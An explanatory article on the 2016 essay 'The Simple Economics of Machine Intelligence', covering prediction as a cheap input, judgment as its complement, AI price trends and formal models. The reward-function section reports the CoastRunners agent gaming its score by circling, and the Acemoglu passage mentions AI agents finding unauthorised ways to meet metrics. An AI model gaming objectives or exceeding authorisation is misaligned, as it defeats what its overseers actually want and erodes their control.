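# "The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence": the 2016 essay by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb

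## The essay and the economics it rests on

*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) is a short essay by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto. They used "machine intelligence" to mean the machine learning systems of the time, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by people. The economists argued that these systems do one thing, prediction, and that the systems' economic effects would follow from prediction becoming cheap. They expected human judgment to become more valuable as a result. They developed the idea in a companion article for *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 2017 and in a book, *Prediction Machines*, in 2018.

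All three were professors at the university's business school, the Rotman School of Management, and according to the school they had built their careers on the economics of the internet. In 2012 Agrawal founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto programme that trains and mentors founders of very young technology companies. Gans was its chief economist and Goldfarb its chief data scientist.

In the Lab's first year, a start-up called Chematria, now Atomwise, arrived with a new AI technique for discovering drugs. While the Lab was working with the company, a team of Toronto graduate students won ImageNet, a competition in which programs identify what is in a picture. They won by such a margin that the following year every finalist used their method, deep learning. Agrawal gives both events as reasons the Lab opened a separate stream for AI companies in the University of Toronto's interview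 *'We will have raised Canada’s game'*.

More start-ups came, all claiming to do AI, and Gans told UX Magazine that the three economists began to wonder what the founders were talking about. They concluded that the talk of artificial brains was about an advance in statistics, which let computers make predictions faster, better and at lower cost. Businesses wanted to know how much attention to give AI, and Gans describes the economists' part as taking a thrilling term and making it "completely boring". They did this by asking what the technology had made cheap.

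"The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence" appeared on *Harvard Business Review*'s website, HBR.org, on 17 November 2016, and was never a feature in the print magazine. When Gans reposted it, he listed its source as "HBR Blogs". On his own blog, Digitopoly, he called it a blog post and announced a much longer version, "Managing the Machines", within the same week. The original has about a thousand words and no data, equations or references, so it is best read as a sketch of an argument that the authors support in other work.

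### Inputs, complements and substitutes

The sketch relies on a little price theory. An input is something people use to produce a good, a service or a decision, as golfers use clubs and balls to play a round. Clubs and balls are also complements because players use them together. If clubs get cheaper, more people play and the demand for balls rises. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) use this example in their Sloan article, *What to Expect from Artificial Intelligence*. A substitute is something people use instead. If some tennis players switch to golf because clubs are cheaper, the demand for rackets falls.

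Greater demand for golf balls may not raise their price, depending on how easily factories can make more of them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb often write that the "value" of a complement rises, but the theory on its own implies only that people will want more of it.

### The argument

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb begin with the excitement over the "New Economy" in 1995. They recall that economists saw the internet as a fall in the cost of search and communication, and so expected more of both, and more of whatever goes with them. They think that is roughly what happened. The essay applies the same reasoning to AI, which can be set out in the following premises.

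1. Technological revolutions make some important activity cheap.
2. Machine intelligence is a prediction technology, so the activity that becomes cheap is prediction.
3. Prediction is an input to transport, farming, health care, retail and much else, so goods and services that depend on it become cheaper too.
4. People use more prediction, both where they already used it and on problems that nobody had treated as prediction before.
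5. The value of things people use together with prediction rises, and the value of things it replaces falls.

Most of this would apply equally to cheap steel. The part specific to AI is the claim that machine intelligence is a prediction technology, and everything after it depends on that claim. A weakness of the opening generalisation is that it rests on a few revolutions described in hindsight, and whoever describes them chooses which activity became cheap. The internet, for example, also made copying cheap, and an economist who started from copying would have looked first at record companies.

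Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's main precedent is the semiconductor, which made arithmetic cheap. The Sloan article notes that "computers" were once people employed to do sums, and the early machines took over censuses and military calculations. Accounting and data analysis already consisted largely of arithmetic, so they became cheaper. Photography was a less obvious case because film cameras capture images through chemistry. Digital cameras record light as numbers and process those numbers by calculation, so engineers could turn photography into an arithmetic problem once calculation cost next to nothing. Demand rose for the hardware and software of digital cameras, which are used together with arithmetic, and fell for film chemicals, which arithmetic replaced.

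The photography example illustrates well how a cheap input can spread into an unrelated trade, but it is much less useful for forecasting. No one in 1960 could have predicted from the price of arithmetic that it would replace photographic film but not oil paint. Gans and colleagues concede that their approach won't answer every specific question about how the technology will develop.

Driving is an example of a task recast as prediction, just as photography was recast as arithmetic. Engineers first tried to automate driving with "if-then" rules, such as slowing down if an object approaches the vehicle. This worked well enough in warehouses and factories, where a programmer could list most of what might happen, but city streets present too many possibilities to list. According to the Sloan article, several research groups found a way around the problem in the early 2000s. They fitted cars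 with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by laser), and recorded the sensor readings while people drove. They then matched those readings, moment by moment, with the driver's steering, braking and acceleration. From millions of miles of such records, a machine could learn to answer the single question of what a human driver would do now.

In the essay's driving example, the prediction of what a good driver would do already contains the decision, whereas someone with a forecast of rain must still decide what to do about it. The driving prediction therefore comes closer to replacing the driver's judgment as well as the driver's forecasts. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) returns to self-driving vehicles but describes the thing predicted as "behavior and surroundings". That fits the essay's scheme better because it leaves the choice of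 response to judgment.

### What counts as prediction

Agrawal and colleagues define prediction in the Sloan article as the ability to "take information you have and generate information you didn't previously have". This is broader than the everyday meaning, because the new information doesn't have to be about the future. Some of their examples are about the future, such as whether a bank customer will default on a loan. But a doctor making a diagnosis is also predicting in this sense, because she uses symptoms to identify a disease the patient already has.

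Image recognition also counts as prediction. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use the example of identifying the apples in a basket of groceries. A programmer could describe an apple by colour and shape, but other things are red and round, and each refinement of the description brings new exceptions. A machine learning system is instead trained on millions of pictures with the objects named, and learns which colours, shapes, textures and settings tend to go with the word "apple". It can then use the pixels in a new picture to predict the missing name.

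Taken literally, the definition covers too much. Adding up a column of figures also produces information that one did not have before, so cheap arithmetic would always have counted as cheap prediction. A rule-based medical program that turns symptoms into a diagnosis would count as well. Yet in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a draft dated six weeks after the essay, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) deny that the rule-based AI of the 1960s and 1970s was a prediction technology. They evidently mean statistical prediction, in which a system infers something uncertain from patterns in past data. Their model narrows the idea further to predictions about the "state of the world", the uncertain fact on which an action's payoff depends.

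Economists had long used statistics to predict, and they had begun using machine learning before 2016. The essay's closest forerunner is *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues. It compares two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that policy research had concentrated on problems like the rain dance and neglected those like the umbrella, for which it was also using the wrong tools. As they explain in their abstract, simple regression aims at unbiased estimates of coefficients, but the task in these problems is to make the prediction error small, which is what machine learning aims to do.

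"Prediction Policy Problems" deals with method, specifically which questions call for prediction and how to answer them well. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb took prediction as given and asked how a drop in its price affects the amount people buy and everything they use with it. They also questioned an assumption in that paper's umbrella story. The person looking at the clouds needs only the chance of rain, because that person already knows how unpleasant it is to get wet and how tiresome it is to carry an umbrella on a dry day. Gans, who also uses an umbrella example, calls weighing these against each other judgment. Standard decision theory assumes this weighing has already happened, but Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treated it as work that somebody has to do.

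### Has prediction become cheaper?

In 2016 and 2017, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb gave reasons why the cost of prediction should be falling, including faster computers, more data, better sensors and better algorithms, but they gave no series of prices. Their evidence was that image recognition and translation had gone "from clunky to nearly perfect", which is a gain in quality. To measure a fall in price, one has to compare the cost of results of the same quality from one year to the next.

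The research group Epoch AI has since done this for language models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. On one of them, GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level, a score of 75% required OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Across the benchmarks, the price fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. That is four times the pace of the price decline in DNA sequencing and 18 times that in lithium batteries.

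The rate of decline varied widely around that average. Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on game puzzles and 16 to 19 on mathematics. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a given level, by a factor of 75 a year, but two years later that had slowed to 4.7. The decline was not always steady, either. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

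Roodman and Bye measure what they call the "price of thought". If a language model's answer counts as a prediction, as Gans holds, this is also a price of prediction in the broad sense that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use. The question is the information one has, the answer is the information one lacks, and the score fixes the accuracy. The exam's marking scheme also settles what a right answer is worth. But this is the price of only one sort of prediction. The essay's examples were demand forecasts, stock control and medical diagnosis, and for those the main expense may lie in collecting the data and building the system, which a price per question leaves out. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) also starts its series in 2023, and the coarser evidence for earlier years goes back only to November 2021. The figures therefore support the essay's premise for recent language models but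 cannot confirm it for the machine learning of 2016.

The price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance also differs from prices across the market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model capability and estimated how the price of a token, the fragment of text by which sellers bill, changed at constant quality. It fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, an annual factor of 1.7, compared with Epoch's 13. The average posted price of the benchmarked models on sale rose slightly, and the whole decline came from newer models being more capable. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a method closer to Epoch's and estimated that the price of a given benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year.

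The direction matters more to the essay's argument than the exact rate, and these estimates agree on the direction. A factor of 1.7 a year is still a steep fall for any input, though it would give firms longer to adjust than a factor of 13.

There is less evidence on the cost of completing a whole task. A more capable model may use more tokens to reach an answer, and Zhu found no established decline in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. This does not refute Epoch's result. Zhu had token counts from only one point in time, the summer of 2026, and for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch's data.

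## Judgment and data: what the essay says becomes more valuable

The essay's claim that cheap prediction makes judgment more valuable depends on dividing every human activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcomes. The essay illustrates this division with a patient who goes to the doctor in pain.

1. Data: the doctor takes x-rays and blood tests and monitors the patient.
2. Prediction: the doctor diagnoses the problem and works out that treatment A would probably lead to one result and treatment B to another.
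3. Judgment: the doctor weighs the options against the patient's age, lifestyle and family status, suggests treatment A, and asks how the patient feels about the risks and side effects.
4. Action: the doctor administers treatment A.
5. Outcome: the patient recovers fully, with minor side effects.

The economists expect human skill at prediction to lose value when machines can predict well. They expect judgment to gain value because doctors use it together with prediction. If diagnosis becomes cheap and convenient, people will seek it more often, and doctors will find more conditions early enough to treat. Each of those conditions requires a decision about treatment. The economists argue that more decisions will increase demand for ethics and emotional support, which they assume humans provide.

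The steps are harder to separate than they appear in the list. A reader commenting on the essay on Gans's blog pointed out that age and lifestyle are more data for predicting the outcome. If older patients recover slowly from treatment A, a machine could learn that fact about the treatment. Only the patient's feelings about the risks are left to judgment.

The prediction step also requires more than finding patterns. Predicting what treatment A would do means working out cause and effect, which is closer to Kleinberg and colleagues' rain dance than to their umbrella. Doctors give different treatments to different patients, so those on treatment A may have done better only because doctors chose it for healthier patients, and cheaper machine learning doesn't remove that problem.

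Another reader doubted that early diagnosis would create more work in ethics and emotional support. Better prediction should mean fewer emergencies and fewer late or hopeless interventions, which involve the most distress and the hardest choices. This reader also expected former programmers and bankers to move into work that requires empathy, which would lower its price. As in the golf ball problem, the price of a complement depends on supply as well as demand.

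### The meanings of judgment

In the Sloan article, Agrawal and colleagues define judgment as "the ability to make considered decisions", which includes understanding how actions will affect outcomes given predictions. This definition is broader than weighing one outcome against another. They name several skills that might count as judgment, and admit that they can only speculate about which will matter most.

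| Skill | Example in the essay or the Sloan article | Does it settle what an outcome is worth? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing outcomes | Choosing between treatments with different side effects | Yes |
| Ethical judgment | A security guard acting on a forecast of crime | Partly; it also takes an accurate reading of the situation |
| Emotional intelligence | A nurse comforting a patient, or a greeter welcoming shoppers | No |
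| Artistic taste | No example | Yes, when the question is which work is better |
| Defining tasks | A manager deciding what a system should predict | Partly; it also takes knowledge of what the system can do |

Setting preferences is different in kind from the other skills. If a patient would rather put up with nausea than a scar, no doctor or machine can show that this is a mistake. But a person or a machine can comfort the patient well or badly. Cheap prediction affects the demand for comfort only by changing the number of patients and what is wrong with them. By the same reasoning, it would also raise the demand for bandages and hospital beds, which are not forms of judgment.

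The essay's loose use of "judgment" matters most in the advice to managers. Agrawal and colleagues observe that hiring and promotion rest on prediction, because a manager has to guess which candidate will succeed. They expect managers to be worth more for mentoring, emotional support and upholding ethical standards as machines take over the guessing. They also want managers to choose what a system predicts and to weigh the harm different errors would do. Executives are advised to shift staff training from prediction to judgment, but a course in empathy has little in common with a course in specifying objectives, and a firm can't work out from the economic argument which to buy.

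In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb later separated one of these skills from the rest: "opportunity judgment", the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve a process. They also no longer assume that every tool for thinking complements judgment.

### Can a machine predict judgment?

The first comment under the essay raised the most serious objection. The reader asked why a machine that can predict what people would agree on in an ethical question can't adopt that answer. The essay's self-driving car already copies human drivers in this way. The reader expected the answers to difficult ethical questions to be hard to predict, at least until machines had more data on what people decide. But prediction has limits in every field, so those limits can't separate judgment from prediction.

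A commenter replied with a more precise version of the objection. The economists seemed to assume that machines predict an "exogenous state of the world", a fact that doesn't depend on the decision-maker's choice, such as whether it will rain. Judgment complements such predictions, the commenter argued, but a prediction of what a person will do substitutes for judgment.

This distinction exposes a problem with one of the Sloan article's examples. Google's Inbox proposed several short replies to an email and let the user pick one. The article presents this as a case where cheaper prediction could make human judgment more valuable, because picking is faster than typing and the user can answer more emails. But Inbox was predicting a human action, namely what the user would want to write. The user's judgment was still needed because the predictions were poor. *The Trade-Off Every AI Company Will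 Make* (Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2017) reports that users liked the product even with a 70% failure rate. If the failure rate were near zero, there would be little reason to have the user choose.

The economists conceded part of this in the original essay, where they wrote that the line between judgment and prediction "isn't clear cut" and that some judgment tasks would become a series of predictions. The Sloan article gives the example of x.ai, a New York start-up whose virtual assistant scheduled meetings by email. Its developers had the assistant study how people arrange meetings, so that it could learn to anticipate their choices without a written list of good outcomes. Agrawal and colleagues therefore call the judgment in a task a "moving target" and expect people to keep adapting to new situations that require judgment.

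They also write that the number of tasks in which judgment is hard to describe will decline as prediction gets cheaper. In their account, then, cheaper prediction increases the number of decisions people want to make but reduces the share for which they need another person. The essay concludes that the value of judgment will rise "overall", but neither article gives a reason to think that the first effect is larger.

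One commenter suggested why people might still want humans to make judgments that machines can imitate. Suppose a machine recommends against an expensive treatment because the patient has a 10% chance of survival. The family may resent the decision and sue, even if the prediction was right, whereas a doctor can discuss the choice with them. This plausibly explains why hospitals would keep doctors involved, but the argument is about whom people will accept as a decision-maker, and it would hold even if the machine had better judgment.

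### Reward function engineering

*AI leads to reward function engineering* (Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2017), published eight months after the essay, defines judgment more fully, as working out the reward to a particular action in a particular environment. It no longer covers empathy or bedside manner, only the part of judgment that determines what outcomes are worth. Their formal papers use the word similarly, for the process of determining payoffs.

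Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use the example of a credit card network that must approve or decline each transaction. A machine estimates the probability of fraud, *p*, but someone at the network has to judge how costly each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment costs the network $200 and declining an honest one costs it $20 in goodwill. Approving then costs 200*p* on average and declining costs 20(1 − *p*), so the network should decline when *p* is above 20/220, or about 9%. For a wealthy customer whose annoyance would cost the network $100, the threshold rises to 100/300, or about 33%.

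The same example also raises a difficulty for the economists' thesis. They note that with perfect predictions the network would decline every fraud and approve everything else. In that case *p* is always 0 or 1, both thresholds lead to the same decision, and nobody needs to know what an annoyed customer costs. So when prediction is nearly perfect, improving it makes this judgment less useful. In their formal work, Agrawal and colleagues likewise conclude that not all human judgment will complement AI.

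Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb accept that a machine could calculate the costs and benefits from customer data, but someone would first have to tell it which measure of profit to use. They call this reward function engineering, and use the boat-racing game CoastRunners to show how it can go wrong. Researchers trained an AI to maximise its score in the game, and it learned to earn points by going round in circles instead of finishing the course. A company faces the same risk whenever the goal it gives a machine differs from what it wants, because the machine may pursue that goal at the expense of everything else.

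People can set rewards in advance, as the makers of self-driving cars must, because the car has to act as soon as it has a prediction. When there are too many possible predictions to value beforehand, a person waits for the prediction and then works out what each action would be worth. This difference strongly affects the demand for labour, because each additional prediction creates more work for people only when they judge case by case. A small team can set the rewards for a million cars, and adding more cars requires no more judgment.

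This reply partly answers the readers' objection. A machine that imitates people gets its preferences from them, so someone still has to choose whom it imitates. Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb had raised this problem in their March article about Tesla, which learned from customers who were willing to try its autonomous features. Those customers may be more willing to take risks than the average driver, and the economists asked whom the company was training its machines to be like. Choosing the drivers is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, though the company can make that judgment once for a whole fleet.

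The economists were more cautious about jobs in the July article than in the essay, where they had written that cheap prediction "does not spell doom for human jobs". They now thought it too early to tell whether machine prediction would increase or decrease the total amount of human work in decision-making, but they still had "little doubt" that demand for reward function engineering would flourish.

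### Whether judgment gains value or only survives

Gans returned to the point nine years later in an exchange on Twitter with Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu asked whose objectives AI systems serve, given that the interests of AI leaders differ from those of American workers and of people in the developing world. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, answered that in machine learning "there is always a human choosing the objective function", the measure that training pushes a system to improve. He says that the loss function, which scores a model's errors during training, expresses someone's preferences, and that guardrails do too. He adds that the people who rate a model's answers impose their own judgment on it.

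Even if Gans is right, his statement shows only that some human judgment remains, while the essay predicted that people would want more of it. His statement would still be true if a few hundred people chose the objectives for systems that everyone else used, and there could then be far less paid work for human judgment than there was in 2016. Gans himself describes something like this when he writes that people in AI labs push their choices onto the AI, and through it onto everyone else.

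A better argument that judgment will become more valuable is that bad objectives can do more harm as companies delegate more to machines. A bad objective does no harm in a boat-racing game, but a company that lets machines make most of its decisions could lose a great deal from one. Acemoglu raised this sort of worry in the exchange, that AI agents find unauthorised ways to satisfy metrics nobody could fully specify. The more companies delegate, the more they should be willing to pay someone who sets objectives well. This argument supports high pay for a scarce skill, but it doesn't imply that many people will have the skill or that employers will need many who do.

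Evidence from workplaces is thin so far. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on people working with AI and concluded that the human role should move towards specification, verification and oversight. They found experimental support for this shift but described it as "barely visible in field labor-market data". Of the three tasks, specification is closest to judgment in the economists' strict sense. Verification often means checking facts, which a machine may also learn to do.

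One reader of the essay asked what would happen if machines alone did better than humans and machines together. In their review, Margondai and colleagues report that simply combining the two often produces worse results than the better of the two achieves alone. Most of the experiments in the largest analysis they cite predate the leading language models and used simpler systems, so the result may not apply to newer ones. Where it does, adding a human to the machine's prediction makes the decision worse, and an employer has little reason to pay for the human's judgment.

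### Data as a complement

Data is the first of the essay's five components, and prediction requires it. By the economists' own reasoning, cheaper prediction should raise the demand for data such as x-rays and blood tests as surely as the demand for judgment, but they never say so in the essay. In the Sloan article they argue the reverse, that prediction becomes more valuable when data is more widely available.

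In "The Trade-Off Every AI Company Will Make" (HBR.org, March 2017), Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb treat data as worth taking risks to get. They compare machines with new employees, who start work once they are good enough and improve on the job. A cashier can start almost at once, but an American airline pilot needs at least 1,500 hours of flight time. Companies likewise have to decide when to release a learning machine. Releasing it early brings more data and faster learning, but its mistakes may harm customers and the brand.

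For Inbox the choice was easy because a bad suggestion wasted only a little space on the screen. Google's first self-driving cars learned from specialist drivers in a limited number of vehicles, which was safe but exposed the system to few of the rare situations that cause accidents. Tesla put sensors in all its recent models and collected data from its customers' driving. Tesla also needed the cars to drive themselves to see when the human intervened. Some drivers found this frightening, and a driver who switches the feature off no longer supplies that data.

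Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb give the fullest treatment in *Is your data really oil?* (January 2018), where they ask whether a company's stored data will protect it as AI spreads. They distinguish the data a company uses to build a prediction machine from the data it uses to run one. Ten years of yogurt sales data can train a model to forecast sales, but forecasting next week's sales also requires current figures from the business. The old records bring a one-time benefit, and they are worth less if many other yogurt sellers have similar ones. Current data keeps its value because the company needs it for every new forecast and can use it to improve the model.

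This argument is more careful than the one about judgment because it takes supply into account. Cheap prediction can increase the use of data in general without making the owner of common data richer. But the economists go too far when they say training data is no longer useful once a company has trained a model on it. Unlike oil, data isn't used up, so a company can train a better algorithm on the same records later. Successive teams of researchers did this with ImageNet, training better programs on largely the same pictures.

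Agrawal stated the general claim outright in a 2024 podcast interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI*. He said that data, judgment and action are complements to prediction, and that all three become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper.

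## When better prediction raises or lowers the value of judgment

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a formal paper that Agrawal and colleagues had drafted by 30 December 2016, shows that better prediction can make one kind of judgment more valuable and another kind less valuable. It therefore does not support such a general claim about judgment.

### A safe action and a risky one

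In the 2016 model, someone chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always has a payoff of *S*. The risky action has a payoff of *R* if the state of the world is good and *r* if it is bad, where *R* > *S* > *r*, and the two states are equally likely. A machine identifies the true state with probability *e* and otherwise gives no information, so better prediction means a higher *e*.

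Agrawal and colleagues assume that ½(*R* + *r*) < *S*, so a person with no prediction chooses the safe option. With a prediction, the person takes the risk whenever the machine predicts a good state. Better prediction therefore leads to more risk-taking and a higher average payoff, though results may vary more.

Judgment matters because *R* is only an estimate. The risky action has a hidden opportunity that adds Δ to *R* with probability ρ/2, or a hidden cost that subtracts Δ with the same probability, but never both. Judgment is the ability to notice them before acting, and Agrawal and colleagues treat noticing opportunities and noticing costs as separate skills. They also assume that either discovery can change a decision. A known opportunity justifies the risky action even when the state is unknown (½(*R* + Δ) + ½*r* > *S*), and a known cost rules it out even when the state is certainly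 good (*R* − Δ < *S*).

Suppose the safe action yields 6 and the risky one yields either 10 or 0. A hidden opportunity raises the 10 to 16 and a hidden cost lowers it to 4, each with probability 0.2. These numbers satisfy the three assumptions, because 5 < 6, 8 > 6 and 4 < 6. Suppose also that the person never misses an opportunity or a cost.

Spotting a cost changes the decision only if the machine has identified the good state, which happens with probability *e*/2. Otherwise the person would choose the safe option anyway. The cost is present one time in five, and avoiding it raises the payoff from 4 to 6, so this skill is worth *e*/2 × 0.2 × 2, or 0.2*e*.

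Spotting an opportunity changes the decision only if the machine has given no information. If the machine has identified the good state, the person is already taking the risk, and in the bad state the opportunity has no payoff. Without a prediction, an opportunity raises the average payoff of the risky action to 8, 2 more than that of the safe action. Spotting opportunities is therefore worth (1 − *e*) × 0.2 × 2, or 0.4(1 − *e*).

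| Value of | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting hidden costs | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Spotting hidden opportunities | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Both skills together | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Judgment is valuable only when it changes what a person does. When predictions are poor, people mostly choose the safe option, so judgment helps them by finding reasons to take a risk. As predictions improve, people take risks more often, and judgment helps by finding reasons to hold back.

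For someone equally good at both skills, Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment are complements only if *S* − *r* > 2(*R* − *S*), that is, only if the possible loss from the risky action is more than twice the possible gain. In the example, the loss is 6 and twice the gain is 8, so the total value of judgment falls as prediction improves. If the safe action paid 7 instead of 6, the condition would hold, and the total would rise from 0.225 to 0.275. The essay's general advice to invest in judgment can therefore be right for one firm and wrong for another with slightly different payoffs.

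The model doesn't refute the essay, because it calculates the value of judgment in a single decision, whereas the essay predicted that people would make more decisions. In the original example, the value of judgment per decision falls from 0.35 to 0.25, so the number of decisions would have to rise by 40% to make up for it. That could easily happen if prediction became very cheap, but the model can't show whether it would. The model also measures the most a decision-maker would pay for judgment, which may be well above the going wage.

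Agrawal and colleagues apply the model to radiology. A doctor who suspects a tumour can order an invasive examination, which is costly but conclusive, or rely on a scan alone. The invasive examination is the safe action in the model. If machines read scans better, doctors will order fewer invasive examinations, and judgment about when to order one despite a reassuring scan will become more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether a radiologist is the best person to make that decision.

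Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also consider someone responsible for many decisions, who gets worse at spotting hidden costs the more decisions they watch. This person does best to watch the decisions with the largest hidden costs and opportunities and leave the rest to the machine's prediction. Some of the decisions left to the machine would have turned out better with human judgment. Under certain conditions, better prediction leads the person to hand over more of them.

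The authors expect machines to learn some of this judgment. Each time a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the machine gets an example of when such costs arise. Employees who realise this have a reason to sabotage the training. Rare events and privacy also limit the number of examples. In the May 2018 version, Agrawal and colleagues call judgment uniquely human only "at the moment".

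### Judgment that takes time

In the 2016 model, people notice hidden costs and opportunities without effort. In the 2019 chapter "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity", judgment takes time because a person has to work out the payoff *u*(*x*, θ) for each combination of action *x* and state θ.

The model again has two states and a safe action with a payoff of *S*. In each state the risky action has a payoff of either *R* or *r*, and the person doesn't know which without thinking about that state. The probability that it is *R* is *v*. Each period of thought has some chance of revealing the payoff, and delay makes any payoff worth less. Let *q* be the average share of a payoff's value that remains after the time taken to judge one state, so that *q* is close to 1 when judgment is quick.

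Prediction alone has no value in this model, because knowing the state is no help to someone who doesn't know the risky action's payoff in that state. Judgment can be useful without prediction, but with no prediction to show which state to think about, the person may spend time on one that never occurs.

The table shows how the two interact, again using payoffs of 6, 10 and 0, with equally likely states and *v* = 0.5. It compares the average payoff when there is no prediction to the average payoff when the machine always identifies the state.

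| *q* | Without prediction | With prediction | Gain from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 (play safe) | 6 (play safe) | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6 (play safe) | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 6.075 (judge one state) | 7.2 | 1.125 |
| 1.0 | 7 (judge the second state if the first favours the risk) | 8 | 1 |

When judgment is very slow, the person doesn't bother with it and so has no use for a prediction. As judgment gets quicker, the prediction becomes more useful, so the two are complements. But once *q* passes about 0.94, the person thinks quickly enough to consider both states without a prediction. Faster thinking then helps more without a prediction than with one, because the person may have two states to judge instead of one, so prediction and judgment become substitutes.

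Agrawal and colleagues summarise this by calling prediction and judgment complements as long as judgment "is not too difficult". Their summary leaves out their other finding, that the two also stop being complements when judgment is easy enough. People who already understand their choices well may gain less from better predictions than people who are slower to weigh them up.

The chapter then considers situations with many possible states. Some are so common that people already know the best response, and programmers can build it into a machine. Others are too rare for the machine to recognise, so it can follow a default rule. People are needed for the states in between, which the machine can recognise but nobody has yet worked out how to handle. Better prediction adds states to this middle group and so creates work for people. As people work out the right responses, programmers can automate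 them, which removes that work. The chapter doesn't estimate which happens faster.

This also explains why the most complex tasks may not stay with human workers, although economists often assume they will. If nobody can tell which state has occurred, a machine can apply the default rule as well as a person can.

In "The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind", Agrawal and colleagues found that "opportunity judgment" always complements tools for thinking, whereas in the 2016 model spotting opportunities was a substitute for prediction. The results are compatible because the 2016 opportunities are extra payoffs from an action the person is already considering, while those in "Bicycles" are chances to start or improve a process. Such chances are plausibly worth more when tools make them easier to act on.

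### Automating a prediction or a whole decision

A rise in the value of judgment helps workers only if people do the judging. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish prediction tasks from decision tasks. They call the two perfect complements, because a prediction has no value unless it informs a decision. But a machine can make the decision too, so their complementarity doesn't guarantee more work for people.

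Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe four direct effects on labour. Machines replace people in prediction tasks. Better predictions can also make it worthwhile to automate the decisions that follow, make people more productive at those decisions, or allow decisions that used to be too uncertain to attempt. The last effect was still largely speculative in 2019.

Companies can automate a whole decision when they can set the responses in advance, as with self-driving cars. Automation is more worthwhile if a machine can act faster than a person. A human driver can do little with a warning that the car will crash in a fraction of a second, but an automatic braking system can respond to it. The mining company Rio Tinto introduced self-driving trucks at its remote iron-ore sites in Australia, where drivers were expensive and the roads were more predictable than city streets.

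Bail decisions would still require human judgment if machines gave judges better predictions. A judge has to predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime, and weigh those risks against the harm of keeping someone in jail. Agrawal and colleagues cite simulations in which machine predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. People would still have to decide which of these improvements society should prefer. Judges would decide roughly the same number of cases, so the predictions wouldn't create much extra work for them.

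The same software can replace one worker and help another. Gmail's Smart Reply, like Inbox, suggests replies to emails. A US government database lists drafting answers to routine enquiries as a task in nine occupations. An executive assistant usually drafts replies for someone else to approve, so the software takes over the assistant's whole part in the task. An insurance clerk who answers emails directly still chooses what to send. The effect depends on who has the authority to decide, and an assistant may have excellent judgment without that authority.

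Agrawal and colleagues list 29 tasks in a radiologist's job, of which image recognition directly affects two. This count may understate the effect on radiologists, because those two tasks could take up much of the working day. Other staff might also take over some of the remaining tasks, so demand for radiologists could fall even as demand for medical judgment rose. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the net effect on jobs is an empirical question and will vary between industries.

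### When people gain from an AI's forecast

The bail and radiology examples rest on the assumption that people can make good use of a machine's predictions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when people can do so without knowing how good the predictions are. A scientist, for instance, can easily ask a language model to forecast the results of hundreds of experiments but has the resources to run only a few of them.

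In Byun and Wilder's model, a person makes a forecast and also sees the AI's. The person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how often the two agree, but not how accurate the AI's forecasts are. Byun and Wilder looked for a way of combining the forecasts that would be sure to beat the person's own for any plausible level of AI accuracy.

If the person knew the AI's quality, any new information in its forecasts would help. Without that knowledge, a guaranteed gain depends on the errors. If the AI tends to guess too low when the person guesses too high, giving its forecast a little weight always helps, provided the AI is known to have at least some minimum connection with the truth. If they tend to make the same mistakes, then for forecasts scored by squared error a guaranteed gain requires

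γ < δ × Var(*h* | θ) / Var(*h*).

Here *h* is the person's forecast and θ is the truth. γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. The more their errors move together, the better the AI's forecasts or the worse the person's must be for the condition to hold.

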